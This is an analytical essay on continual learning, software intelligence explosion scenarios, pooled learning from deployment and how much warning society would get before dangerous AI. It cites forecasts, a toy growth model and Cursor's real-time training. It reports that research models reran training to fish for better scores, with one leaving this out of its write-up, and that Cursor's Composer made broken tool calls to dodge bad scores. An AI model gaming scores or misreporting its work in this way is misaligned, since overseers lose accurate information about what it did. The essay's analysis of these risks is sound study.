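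Patel does not expect continual learning to arrive all at once. He argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that laboratories have an incentive to release any innovation quickly, so the public will see a broken early version before it sees a model that learns like a person. He expected "lots of heads up". In December Patel compared continual learning to the ability of models to learn from examples in a prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful that ability could be, and developers are still improving it. He guessed that a first product would probably appear in 2026 and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. Rivals would work out how the first version operated by using it, then copy and improve it. A complete solution that appeared without warning would be "game set match", a phrase he credits to Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but he doesn't think that will happen.

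This answers the idea of a single switch well, but it is less reassuring if the steps come quickly. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo pointed out that *AI 2027* also describes a gradual transition. In that scenario, developers add a training run on real work every week and later every day. The method is crude in early 2027, but developers replace it with a more elegant one by the middle of the year. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as people do by the end of 2028, whereas Patel's date was 2032. Patel expected to wait about seven years when he made his remark about plenty of notice. If Kokotajlo's date is right, legislators who need three and a half years to put a rule into force had to start by the middle of 2025.

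The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, also replying to Patel, gave a different reason to doubt a very rapid jump, which is the amount of computing that learning requires. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. The largest training runs would soon use 10^27, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. A model that learned as much as a gifted person from each experience, with the same amount of computing, would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. Greenblatt infers that real systems will either learn less from each experience or need much more computing to match people. If they need much more, a laboratory could have millions of copies at work and still lack the computing to learn from most of what they do.

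### A trigger, or one more method

Researchers on AI safety forums have argued over the closely related question of whether "autonomous learning", in which a model keeps improving its own weights without new human examples, would set off a fast takeoff.

People who expect a sudden and widespread jump often point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It was one of the first working systems of its kind, and it became superhuman within days. People can learn autonomously too. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. By contrast, a language model that trains repeatedly on the same text soon stops improving. On this view, a developer who got autonomous learning to work reliably in a general model would make an advance in every field at once.

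Sceptics see nothing special about autonomous learning. Developers use whatever training gives them the most ability for their money, which for years was text prediction because text was plentiful. Autonomous learning would produce a jump only if data ran out, nobody found a tolerable substitute for years, and somebody then found an excellent one before anyone had found a mediocre one. The same could be said of any algorithm. Sceptics think developers will more likely use weak versions for some time and improve them steadily, as they have with other techniques.

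The better argument for a sudden jump is that models could learn far more efficiently than they do now. Imagine a researcher with one week to come up with a new experiment. She could read papers in random order, at exactly one second per word, and never go back, or she could follow whatever looked promising and reread the confusing parts. Anyone would choose the second approach, but pretraining is closer to the first. Sceptics accept that the gap is enormous. Reading 10 trillion fragments of text at one second each would take about 317,000 years, and they agree that a model able to learn from that much material as efficiently as a person would be explosive. But they doubt that developers will close the gap in one step.

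*Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about a possible new kind of AI that works more like a brain, argues that most of the work on such a system comes before it is "relevant at all". That would leave little time between the first useful version and a very powerful one. One critic replied under the essay that developers want early returns, so they would combine an immature version with imitation of human data, which would make the system useful sooner and the takeoff more gradual.

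The sceptics seem to me to have the better of this where ordinary jobs are concerned, and the reason lies in AlphaZero itself.

A program can improve on its own only if it can tell its good attempts from bad ones. A chess game ends with a clear result, but in most jobs the feedback comes from customers, patients or colleagues, who respond at human speed. This makes a jump across the whole economy within days unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that takes months.

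### Success that brings more data

Progress could also accelerate without any sudden invention. In the August 2026 predictions from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that the returns to being ahead will grow once deployment becomes part of training. The company with the best model attracts more users, who give the model harder and more useful work. Their feedback improves the model, which attracts still more users.

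Customers would also find it harder to leave. At present a programmer can start a project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code at no extra cost. Once a model had learned a firm's habits over many months, changing supplier would be like firing an experienced employee and training a replacement. Patel expects laboratories to subsidise customers who let models train on their work, much as Google gives away search. Laboratories may also withhold their best models from firms that don't share their data.

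If Patel is right, the owners of data will have less power than Reed hopes. A hospital group that insisted on safety conditions could end up with a worse model than its competitors. It would keep some bargaining power as long as several laboratories wanted its data, but he predicts that the leading laboratories will pull away from the rest.

In December Patel had been much more doubtful that one company would pull far ahead. Companies had talked before about self-reinforcing advantages, from user engagement to synthetic data, yet competition had only become fiercer. The three biggest laboratories swapped rankings every month or so, perhaps because staff moved between them, rumours spread or rivals reverse-engineered products. He also expected each additional copy to learn less than the last. The two views are consistent if experience is harder to copy than a method. A rival can work out how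 a learning feature operates by trying it, but can't easily obtain what the leader's model learned inside ten thousand firms.

The early stages of this process would be hard to recognise as a warning. Outsiders would see rising sales, loyal customers and a product that kept getting better, as they would with any successful software company.

### Earlier release and the loss of caution

Patel also concludes from the Dwarkesh Podcast predictions that laboratories will feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner. If models learn mainly from deployment, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning while it kept Mythos for internal use. A competitor could release a weaker model earlier and use the time to catch up.

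Early release shortens the period in which a laboratory has abilities that nobody outside knows about, but how much this helps with warning depends on whether the danger develops during training or on the job. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January that would become dangerous after eight months of learning on the job. If the laboratory releases it at once, it would become dangerous in September. If the laboratory waits until May, it would become dangerous the following January. Society gets eight months of warning in both cases, but early release loses four months in which the laboratory could have tested the model. If the model is already dangerous when it leaves training, early release is more useful, because outsiders can discover the problem in January instead of May.

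Sutskever told Patel that a lab that stays out of the market avoids the "rat race" and its difficult trade-offs, but that releasing AI systems shows people what powerful AI is like in a way no essay can. Patel added that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

The comparison works best when failures are small and the thing that failed stays the same while engineers study it. A model that learns in use keeps changing, and if copies pool what they learn, a bad habit that one picks up could reach all the others in the next update, before anyone has traced its source. Patel recognizes this problem and thinks alignment techniques would need to change completely. He would replace checks before release with monthly or quarterly inspections.

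### Many small gains

Improvements that look harmless one at a time could also add up to a large change. Patel says in the Dwarkesh Podcast predictions that there are currently fewer than five prominent AI minds, all rather similar because they learned from roughly the same data. He expects them to become more diverse as they learn from different experience.

The cost of running models also supports this case, at least for large organisations. By Patel's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips fully only when writing more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company can generate that much traffic for its own continually updated version, but a single user with a personal version might need over 100 times as much computing for the same work. Big firms would therefore be the most likely to have their own models. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a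 scenario in which such a model learns from a company's code, internal documents and messages until it has more institutional knowledge than any employee.

Suppose 500 companies each have a version like this, and each version gets slightly better every month at purchasing, scheduling or dealing with suppliers. A safety tester who examined any one version would find a competent office system with a narrow range of skills. After two years, the companies might have handed over a large share of their decisions to these systems without anything alarming happening in any single month.

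The jump would come if the developer then merged the versions. One might have learned to process customs paperwork, another to schedule cranes and a third to negotiate with dock workers. None of them could run a port, but the merged model perhaps could, from the day of the merger. This is the most speculative part of the case. Patel admits that merging many separately trained versions may be harder than updating one, although he expects developers to manage it eventually.

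Variety would also bring some protection. Having 500 different systems would give more chances to discover a fault, and a fault in one company's version may not exist in the others. But the company that finds it may prefer to fix it quietly, especially if the fault has been costing its suppliers money.

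## The case that laboratories could outgrow the need for deployment

Patel's jump would still require copies of a model to work in real firms, which outsiders could observe. Other writers think even this deployment would be unnecessary, because they expect AI researchers, most of them eventually automated, to invent a more efficient way of learning first. The real-world data that Reed expects to slow AI down would then matter only at the very end, for a year or so.

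Forethought published the fullest version of this argument in September 2026. Its author looked for a data shortage severe enough to stop rapid progress and did not find one.

### Research first, other work last

Forethought expects three broad periods. The first is scaling, when laboratories carry on much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre, when AI becomes far better at AI research but perhaps improves much more slowly at everything else. The third is broad deployment, when AI learns thousands of jobs from data about each one.

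The explosion starts at roughly the point Forethought calls parity, when a laboratory's AI systems working alone would make as much research progress as its staff working without modern AI. People and AI are good at different things, so together they might do ten times as much research work as the people alone. Experiments also need chips, so progress would speed up by less than that. If research work and computing count equally, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten) and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

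Forethought concedes most about the scaling period. Laboratories have plenty of code to train on but few examples of good research judgement. If training on one task continues to help little with others, they may have to create data for most parts of a researcher's job, which could delay parity significantly. Reed makes the same point in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026. He says that AI research includes coordinating dozens of projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and even making the chips, and that much of the knowledge involved exists only in people's heads.

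Forethought thinks that once an intelligence explosion has begun, missing data can slow it but not stop it. AI research is the one job whose workplace the AI company owns, so the company can watch its models fail there and write new training tasks in response. But it would also face two difficulties.

One difficulty is a "paradigm tax". Models can use today's techniques because they were trained on the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written using them. A technique that an AI invented last month would have no such literature, and a few papers wouldn't be enough, because models learn inefficiently from text. They train on 100,000 to a million times as much of it as a person reads in a lifetime. The other difficulty arises when AI overtakes the best human experts. Until then, a laboratory can get better training examples by hiring better people. Afterwards, AI has to work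 out examples better than any it has seen, which takes a lot of computing.

Forethought argues that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion. For example, without them AI might take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With them, it might take six months and then six weeks. Each step takes 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

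This depends on the overhead staying proportionate, which nobody has tested. Each new technique might be harder to teach than the last, which would raise the overhead. The shortage of chips could also matter more than the shortage of data. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the chip shortage among the strongest objections to such an explosion.

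The outlook depends on r, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time researchers double their cumulative effort. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, and progress slows if it is below 1. Some software improvements work only in larger training runs, and the stock of chips hardly grows during a software explosion. Forethought's data essay acknowledges that this might halve r, which would reduce a value of 1.6 to 0.8 and prevent the explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also puts r below 1 after accounting for computing, and it proposes tests such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

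### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Reed's evidence that models are good only at what they practise comes from trained networks. Forethought agrees that these transfer badly, but learning methods can transfer well. A network trained on chess is hopeless at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, was meant for text and also turned out to work for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and people now use that ability for string theory. On this view, a superhuman AI researcher would need to invent a learning algorithm that picks up jobs at least as quickly as people do, but would not need to know any ordinary job itself.

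Forethought sees several ways AI could learn efficiently enough from limited data to make deployment unnecessary. It is unsure whether training a network from scratch can ever become that efficient. It has more hope for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from the material in its context without any change to its weights, although it thinks the model would have to record what it learns in its own internal code instead of words. Models could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data, or automated researchers could search for a new kind of AI.

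In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* described models that showed little sign of improvement after repeatedly playing Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. Ou has since reported, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do. This is only one game, but board games are Reed's favourite illustration of what models can't learn from reading, and the change took about five months.

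The historical examples show that a learning method can still work in a new field, but not that it will need little data there. All of AlphaZero's games have fixed rules and clear outcomes, and the Transformer design works on images only after training on a great many of them.

Human learning is the only one of the three examples that is both general and efficient. Transformer mentions that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving company Waymo needed. But the teenager has already spent some 17 years among moving objects and other people, which may explain much of the efficiency. Sceptics also point out that self-driving cars followed a development path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly each version can learn from the road.

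### Recording the world's jobs

Even if the efficient learning algorithm exists, it still needs some data about each job. Forethought estimates that collecting this data would take four months, with 1,000 people for each job recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads. That makes 4,000 months of work per job, or about 333 years, which is more than eight forty-year careers.

At one task per worker per day and about 230 working days a year, 333 years of work come to roughly 77,000 examples. Forethought is answering the objection that today's methods would need millions of examples for every job. So the recordings are enough only if the explosion has already produced a much better learner. Otherwise, the same exercise would have to run for years or involve far more people.

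AI companies could afford the recordings. For a thousand occupations a company would need a million volunteers, and paying each of them an extra $1,000 a month for about four months would cost $4 billion. AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data. A million people wearing head cameras would be difficult to hide, though, so even if society had noticed nothing before, it would notice this stage about four months before the recordings were complete.

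Reed doubts that things would go so smoothly. He told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, the company would first need months of recordings. He expects the first attempt to fail, and people would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays would add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for leading laboratories, agrees that raw recordings are too unstructured for current methods, and warns that rushing the work will "just produce slop".

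Reed also passes on a point from Herbie Bradley, who has made similar arguments about deployment, that jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Four months of footage of an insurance office would show how people handled claims before the office adopted AI, but the claims left for people afterwards might be quite different.

McIntyre's objection applies to current methods, which Forethought expects the explosion to replace. The other two objections would still apply with a better algorithm. Forethought itself accepts that AI would take longer to learn skills peculiar to one role, because it would have to shadow the one person who does the job.

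### Firms that refuse to share

Forethought is less certain about whether firms would hand over the data. Many companies rely on private knowledge to keep competitors out, and if they give it to an AI company, their rivals may soon have it too. The most successful sales pitch for business AI now is a promise never to train on the customer's data.

Forethought suggests two ways an AI company could persuade a firm to share its data. The AI company could pay more than the firm ever expects to earn from its knowledge, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because AI trained on the data would create far more value across the economy. Or the two could sign an exclusive deal to train a model that works only for that firm, so the firm would keep its advantage in a different form. AI would learn more slowly under an exclusive deal than if many firms pooled their data. Forethought adds that the deal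 could fail if the firm distrusts the AI company, employees resist training their replacement, or the law restricts the use of customers' records. It thinks the legal problem is modest, since companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers.

Forethought illustrates a flaw in the first answer with a footnote about a sandwich industry. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year, $3 in all. If all three sell their data to the AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third company takes $4 of that because it owns the one scarce ingredient. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before, so no pair wants to sell alone. A deal among all three is also unstable, because at least one of them must receive $3 or less and could get $4 by pulling out. Everyone would be better off if the three could agree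 on an equal split and keep to it, but they may never manage that. Forethought is not sure how realistic the example is.

It still predicts that firms in competitive industries won't be able to refuse AI for long once a competitor has adopted it. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in those industries within a year of the explosion. Hospitals, courts, schools and ministries often face little competition, so this guess doesn't cover a large part of the economy, including the government departments that would have to respond.

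### Judging a learning algorithm without real problems

Reed's essay came out four months before Forethought's but already contains an objection to Forethought's main argument. Reed argues that an isolated laboratory lacks the varied real problems it would need to compare learning algorithms.

Forethought replies that a company can reserve some fields for testing. Its automated researchers could develop a learning algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learns accounting software, the game World of Warcraft and a badly designed government computer system, revising and retesting it if it does poorly. A few tests on physical tasks would check whether it can learn those too. Humans can learn tax law even though evolution never selected for that ability, whereas AI companies would be aiming for a learner that can handle unfamiliar fields and measuring their progress.

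Forethought has the better argument on this point. To judge whether one algorithm learns faster than another, a laboratory needs only a good variety of fields in which it can measure success, and it has those. It doesn't need a reliable measure of negotiating, as it would to judge whether a model can negotiate. Reed's argument is much stronger against a laboratory trying to perfect one particular skill in isolation.

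He is still right, however, that an algorithm researchers choose because it learns well from quick scores may learn badly where there are none, as in managing people or raising a controversial subject with a client. All the fields on Forethought's list can produce a score quickly. *Upper Bound Diary*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, reports a talk by a reinforcement-learning researcher who called overspecialised laboratory algorithms "the greatest sin of our field". The researcher expects work on real-world problems to lead to better algorithms, as Reed would.

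*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. One version removed the scoring function, so the models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress. Efficiency fell by about half for both Claude Opus 5.0 and the older, much weaker Opus 4.5, even though the models built their own tests in almost every run. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If the result holds, losing the score makes models much less efficient, but the effect isn't growing as they improve.

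### How much AI research AI can already do

None of this will happen unless AI reaches parity, and in the autumn of 2026 the evidence on that pointed two ways.

The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attribute 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

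Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. Forethought's rough calculations also predict that the pace of progress in AI as a whole would double at parity. But AI does badly when it has to do research alone.

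*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if one ignores that its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

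Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. This is a small instance of the Goodhart singularity in AI research, where Reed thought models were safest from it. Two newer models scored higher but still below the human method, even though their training data probably included it.

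Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues got a similar result with whole research papers, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers scored the results as conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, but they failed at judging what was worth publishing, abandoning ideas that weren't working and repairing a flawed design.

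Models do better when somebody else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight such problems and recruited 24 experts, at least two for each. On every task, a fixed coding agent ran the experiments that the model or the expert proposed. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth of the cost. That efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results has not improved any faster, and still doubles about every 14.6 months.

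Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model examine 540 of the solutions, and it found none with a truly new component. The laboratory Prime Intellect saw the same when it had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The best agents did much better than the rest, but they used ingredients close to ones already in the literature. This is weaker evidence against the agents than it sounds, because the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study produced no truly new components either, and most research in any field combines things that already exist.

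The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a laboratory can speed up a great deal without any model being able to do research alone. Implementing instructions, monitoring experiments and finding bugs take up much of a researcher's time. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of the Kirgis study, explains that the work AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. If AI does half the work a hundred times faster, the whole goes only about twice as fast. If it does 80 percent of the work at that speed, the whole goes nearly five times as fast. The remaining fifth then limits further gains, and on present evidence it consists largely of choosing questions and recognising good answers.

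A reader of Forethought's essay commented that research judgement has to keep up with a moving frontier, which requires learning from few examples. The explosion may therefore need the efficient learning that Forethought expects it to produce. Forethought answers that people would keep doing the parts for which data is scarce. That would work for the early stages, but it would keep progress partly at human speed.

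Google DeepMind's statements are also mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. By late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements, but the company may have changed in the meantime.

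The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast is probably not independent of METR's findings.

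### When other jobs would feel the change

If AI research is automated first, people in most other jobs may see little change until late. Daniel Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that other work is worth automating in the meantime only to raise money. Because AI companies push constantly on research, its progress is fairly steady, and delays reflect real difficulty. Progress in teaching or fiction is slow mainly because nobody has made it a priority, so it could speed up abruptly once somebody does. Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

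He also suggests that how fast AI seems to be improving depends on how closely a person's own work resembles an AI researcher's. A teacher would then still think AI was improving slowly when it was improving fastest. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of job losses to change public opinion before the dangerous stage, but that requires workers outside AI research to feel the effects before that stage.

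The evidence since Paleka wrote is mixed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animation, rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. That rise is abrupt, but it happened while AI companies were still far from automating research, so the companies haven't neglected other work as completely as Paleka's theory implies. Anyone following the index also had some notice.

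In Forethought's illustrative scenario, an explosion slowed by data problems lasts seven and a half months. The automation that voters notice would begin after that. With another year of broad deployment, most work in competitive industries would be automated nineteen and a half months after parity. Legislators who need three and a half years to put rules into force would have to start almost two years before parity, or nearly three years before if the danger lies in the superintelligence itself and not in its spread.

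Reed would add several years to this timetable, and Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mostly about when the breakthroughs will come. The sceptics it describes think they could take five years, twenty, or longer. Several extra years could give legislators enough time to act when they otherwise wouldn't have it, provided the sign of danger reached them near the start.

So far such signs have reached the public late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is half the length of the explosion Forethought describes.

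## Does learning from deployment speed up or level off?

Reed expects learning on the job to move at the pace of ordinary business, while Patel expects it to go much faster because many copies can pool their lessons. Each view has a real effect to support it. Progress can speed up because a better model attracts more work and so gains more experience. But each further year of experience may teach less than the last, and then progress can slow down even as more copies go to work.

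### A toy model of pooled learning

The simple algebraic model below illustrates how the two effects combine. It is this reference's own, and its numbers are guesses chosen for convenience.

Let E be the pooled experience of all copies of an AI model. The model's ability is E^a, where a describes how strongly ability depends on experience. If a is 0.5, the model needs four times the experience to double its ability. The number of working copies is ability raised to the power b, where b describes how strongly customers respond to a better model. Doubling ability doubles the number of copies if b is 1 and multiplies it by eight if b is 3. Each copy gathers experience at a steady rate, so E grows at a rate equal to the number of copies, which is E^p, where p = a × b.

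If p is below 1, each doubling of experience takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite experience after a finite time, so it must stop being accurate before then. The quantity r in the debate about software explosions has a similar threshold.

Suppose pooled experience starts at E = 1, a sign of danger appears at E = 10 and the danger point is E = 100. Computing power would limit growth, because a company can run and train only as many copies as its chips allow. The last column therefore shows the results with the growth rate capped at 10.

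| p | Example | Warning time without a limit | Warning time with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a = 0.5, b = 1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 1 | a = 0.5, b = 2 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | a = 0.5, b = 3 | 0.43 | 9 |

The limit does not affect the slowest case, because its growth rate reaches 10 only at the danger point. The other two cases have hit the limit by the time the sign appears, so both gain the remaining 90 units of experience at 10 per unit of time, which takes 9 units of time.

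How much warning this gives depends on how long one unit of time is. If it is a year, legislators who need three and a half years would have about ten years to spare in the slowest case. They would be more than a year short in the case with p = 1, and would have only five months in total in the fastest. With limited computing, both of the faster cases would give them enough time. If a unit is only three months, even the slowest case gives just over 3.4 years, slightly less than they need.

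Without the limit, warning time is about 30 times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest, although the two differ only in how customers respond to improvement. But once p reaches 1, the supply of chips can matter more than the exact value of p. In the fast case, where p = 1.5, the sign appears after about three-quarters of the time between the start and the danger point has passed, compared with a quarter when p = 0.5.

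The model counts an hour of any work as equal to an hour of any other and assumes that the results of work are known at once. It ignores everything a laboratory learns without deployment, on which Forethought's whole argument rests. It also leaves out that chips become more plentiful, which would raise the limit, and that customers cannot keep responding strongly, because there is only so much work to hand over. The sign at E = 10 helps only if somebody recognises it.

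### Switching on learning in a million copies

The toy model starts small, but if a developer instead sent a learning method to copies already at work, they would gather a lot of experience from the first day. A million copies running around the clock work 24 million hours a day. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so the copies would gather 12,000 working years of experience daily. If they were spread evenly over a thousand occupations, each occupation would get 12 years a day. Within four weeks, each would pass the 333 years of recorded work per job in Forethought's collection plan.

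Much of this experience would be repetitive. A model learns very little from the ten-thousandth customer asking about a late parcel. The copies also share the same weights until the next update, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a thousand of them may spend a day producing a thousand examples of one lesson. Patel doubted that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the others had missed.

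In the toy model, the gain from more experience depends heavily on the exponent a. If a is 0.5, so that ability grows with the square root of experience, 12,000 years of experience make an AI about 110 times as able as one year does. If a is 0.2, they make it only six or seven times as able.

But pooled learning would be much better than human learning for rare events. Something that happens to a worker once in a forty-year career would happen to the copies about 300 times a day. A reader who disagreed with Patel made a similar point about research, saying he thought even the billionth copy might meet something new. This advantage applies to events that happen separately at different workplaces, such as an unusual engine fault. A million copies advising on investments would all go through the same recession and have to wait years for another.

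### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor has been running a small version of pooled learning on programmers. In March, Jackson and colleagues described its method, which they call real-time RL. The company's product took the name Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Software on users' computers records how they respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these exchanges, converts the users' responses into scores and calculates how to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

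Speed matters because training works best on data that the current version produced. Data from an older version records the behaviour of a model that users no longer have, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on it makes learning harder. It can also reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28 percent more often, sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waited 10.3 percent less time for a response.

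These improvements are useful in a commercial product, but they are small for so much experience. Jackson and colleagues explain that the signal is noisy and that they need large batches of data to see progress. Some of the noise may come from programmers who delete a good edit because the plan has changed, or keep a bad one without reading it. The tests also compare versions at one moment, so they don't measure whether the gains grow or shrink from cycle to cycle, which matters most for estimating p.

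Larger training runs between releases have achieved more. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on CursorBench, up from 52.2 percent for Composer 2. Both started from the same open model, Kimi K2.5, and 85 percent of the computing behind Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. That training may have included some learning from users, and a test score is not comparable with a rate of kept edits. Even so, Cursor clearly still relies on large planned runs.

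Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor originally threw away any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it would then never receive a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the other case, described earlier, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. This fault was subtler, because asking is often the right thing to do.

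Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in real use than in simulation but also harder to hide, because real users want their work done. They argue that each attempt therefore in effect alerts developers to a flaw. This is only partly reassuring, because they also say that a higher score means a better model only if the score captures what users want. In both cases it didn't, so a company that tracked only the score would have seen it improve despite the cheating.

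Cursor's experience shows that a company can pool lessons from a large number of users, change the weights of a working commercial model several times a day and get measurable gains. It is much weaker evidence about other jobs, because Composer gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, and its users are programmers, who can usually run the code and see whether it works. The updates improve skills that the model already had. Nobody has shown that this process can teach a model a new occupation, or that a month of learning in one firm would make Composer the equivalent of an experienced colleague there.

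The same account contains a hint that b, the response of customers, can be large. Jackson and colleagues mention ten- to hundredfold increases in the volume of work their models handle. They don't say how much the models improved over that period, so b can't be calculated, and some of the growth must come from lower prices and new features.

### Notes, long contexts and changed weights

Cursor changes its model's weights, but most AI products that seem to learn do not. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI agents improve with experience, describes a learner as having weights, θ, and a stored state, s, which contains its notes, saved procedures and other records. An update uses some experience, e, to change the pair (θ, s). If the weights are frozen, the update can change only s. Either way, the aim is to do later work better without losing useful earlier abilities.

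Learning through s uses few resources and is easy to undo, and some people think it will be enough. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes this argument by comparison with aircraft, which fly without flapping their wings. With very long contexts, good retrieval of old records and better models to use them, changing the weights may be unnecessary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for a version of this with two linked loops. One updates the agent's stored knowledge, and the other improves how the agent manages its memory, based on task results.

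The same work also describes how, as records pile up, relevant facts get lost among irrelevant ones, replies take longer and the model pays less attention to what matters. Agents then repeat old mistakes and struggle with outdated information. Space is also limited. A context of a million tokens holds perhaps ten books, whereas 12,000 working years of experience would fill a very large library. Copies that pool their lessons as notes have to summarise drastically, and Patel's example of the saxophone students shows what gets lost. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) object to treating the subject as mainly a matter of managing context and avoiding forgetting. They think continual learning is about becoming more competent as the world changes.

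Notes can also do harm when copies share them across different kinds of work. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds and saved what it learned as written skills. When it filed those skills by type of task and used them only for that type, its average performance was 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the unchanging one. The differences are small, and the experiment tested only one model on code repair, but it suggests that pooling lessons from every job may not help with all of them.

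### Forgetting

Changing the weights has a much older problem, catastrophic forgetting, which researchers demonstrated in 1989. It happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, so an adjustment that improves a model's Korean may damage its English or arithmetic.

The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. It works, but it is expensive, and the original data is often unavailable. Transformer describes the extreme form, in which a developer retrains a model on everything it has already learned plus the new material. A company could not retrain this way every night to learn from each working day.

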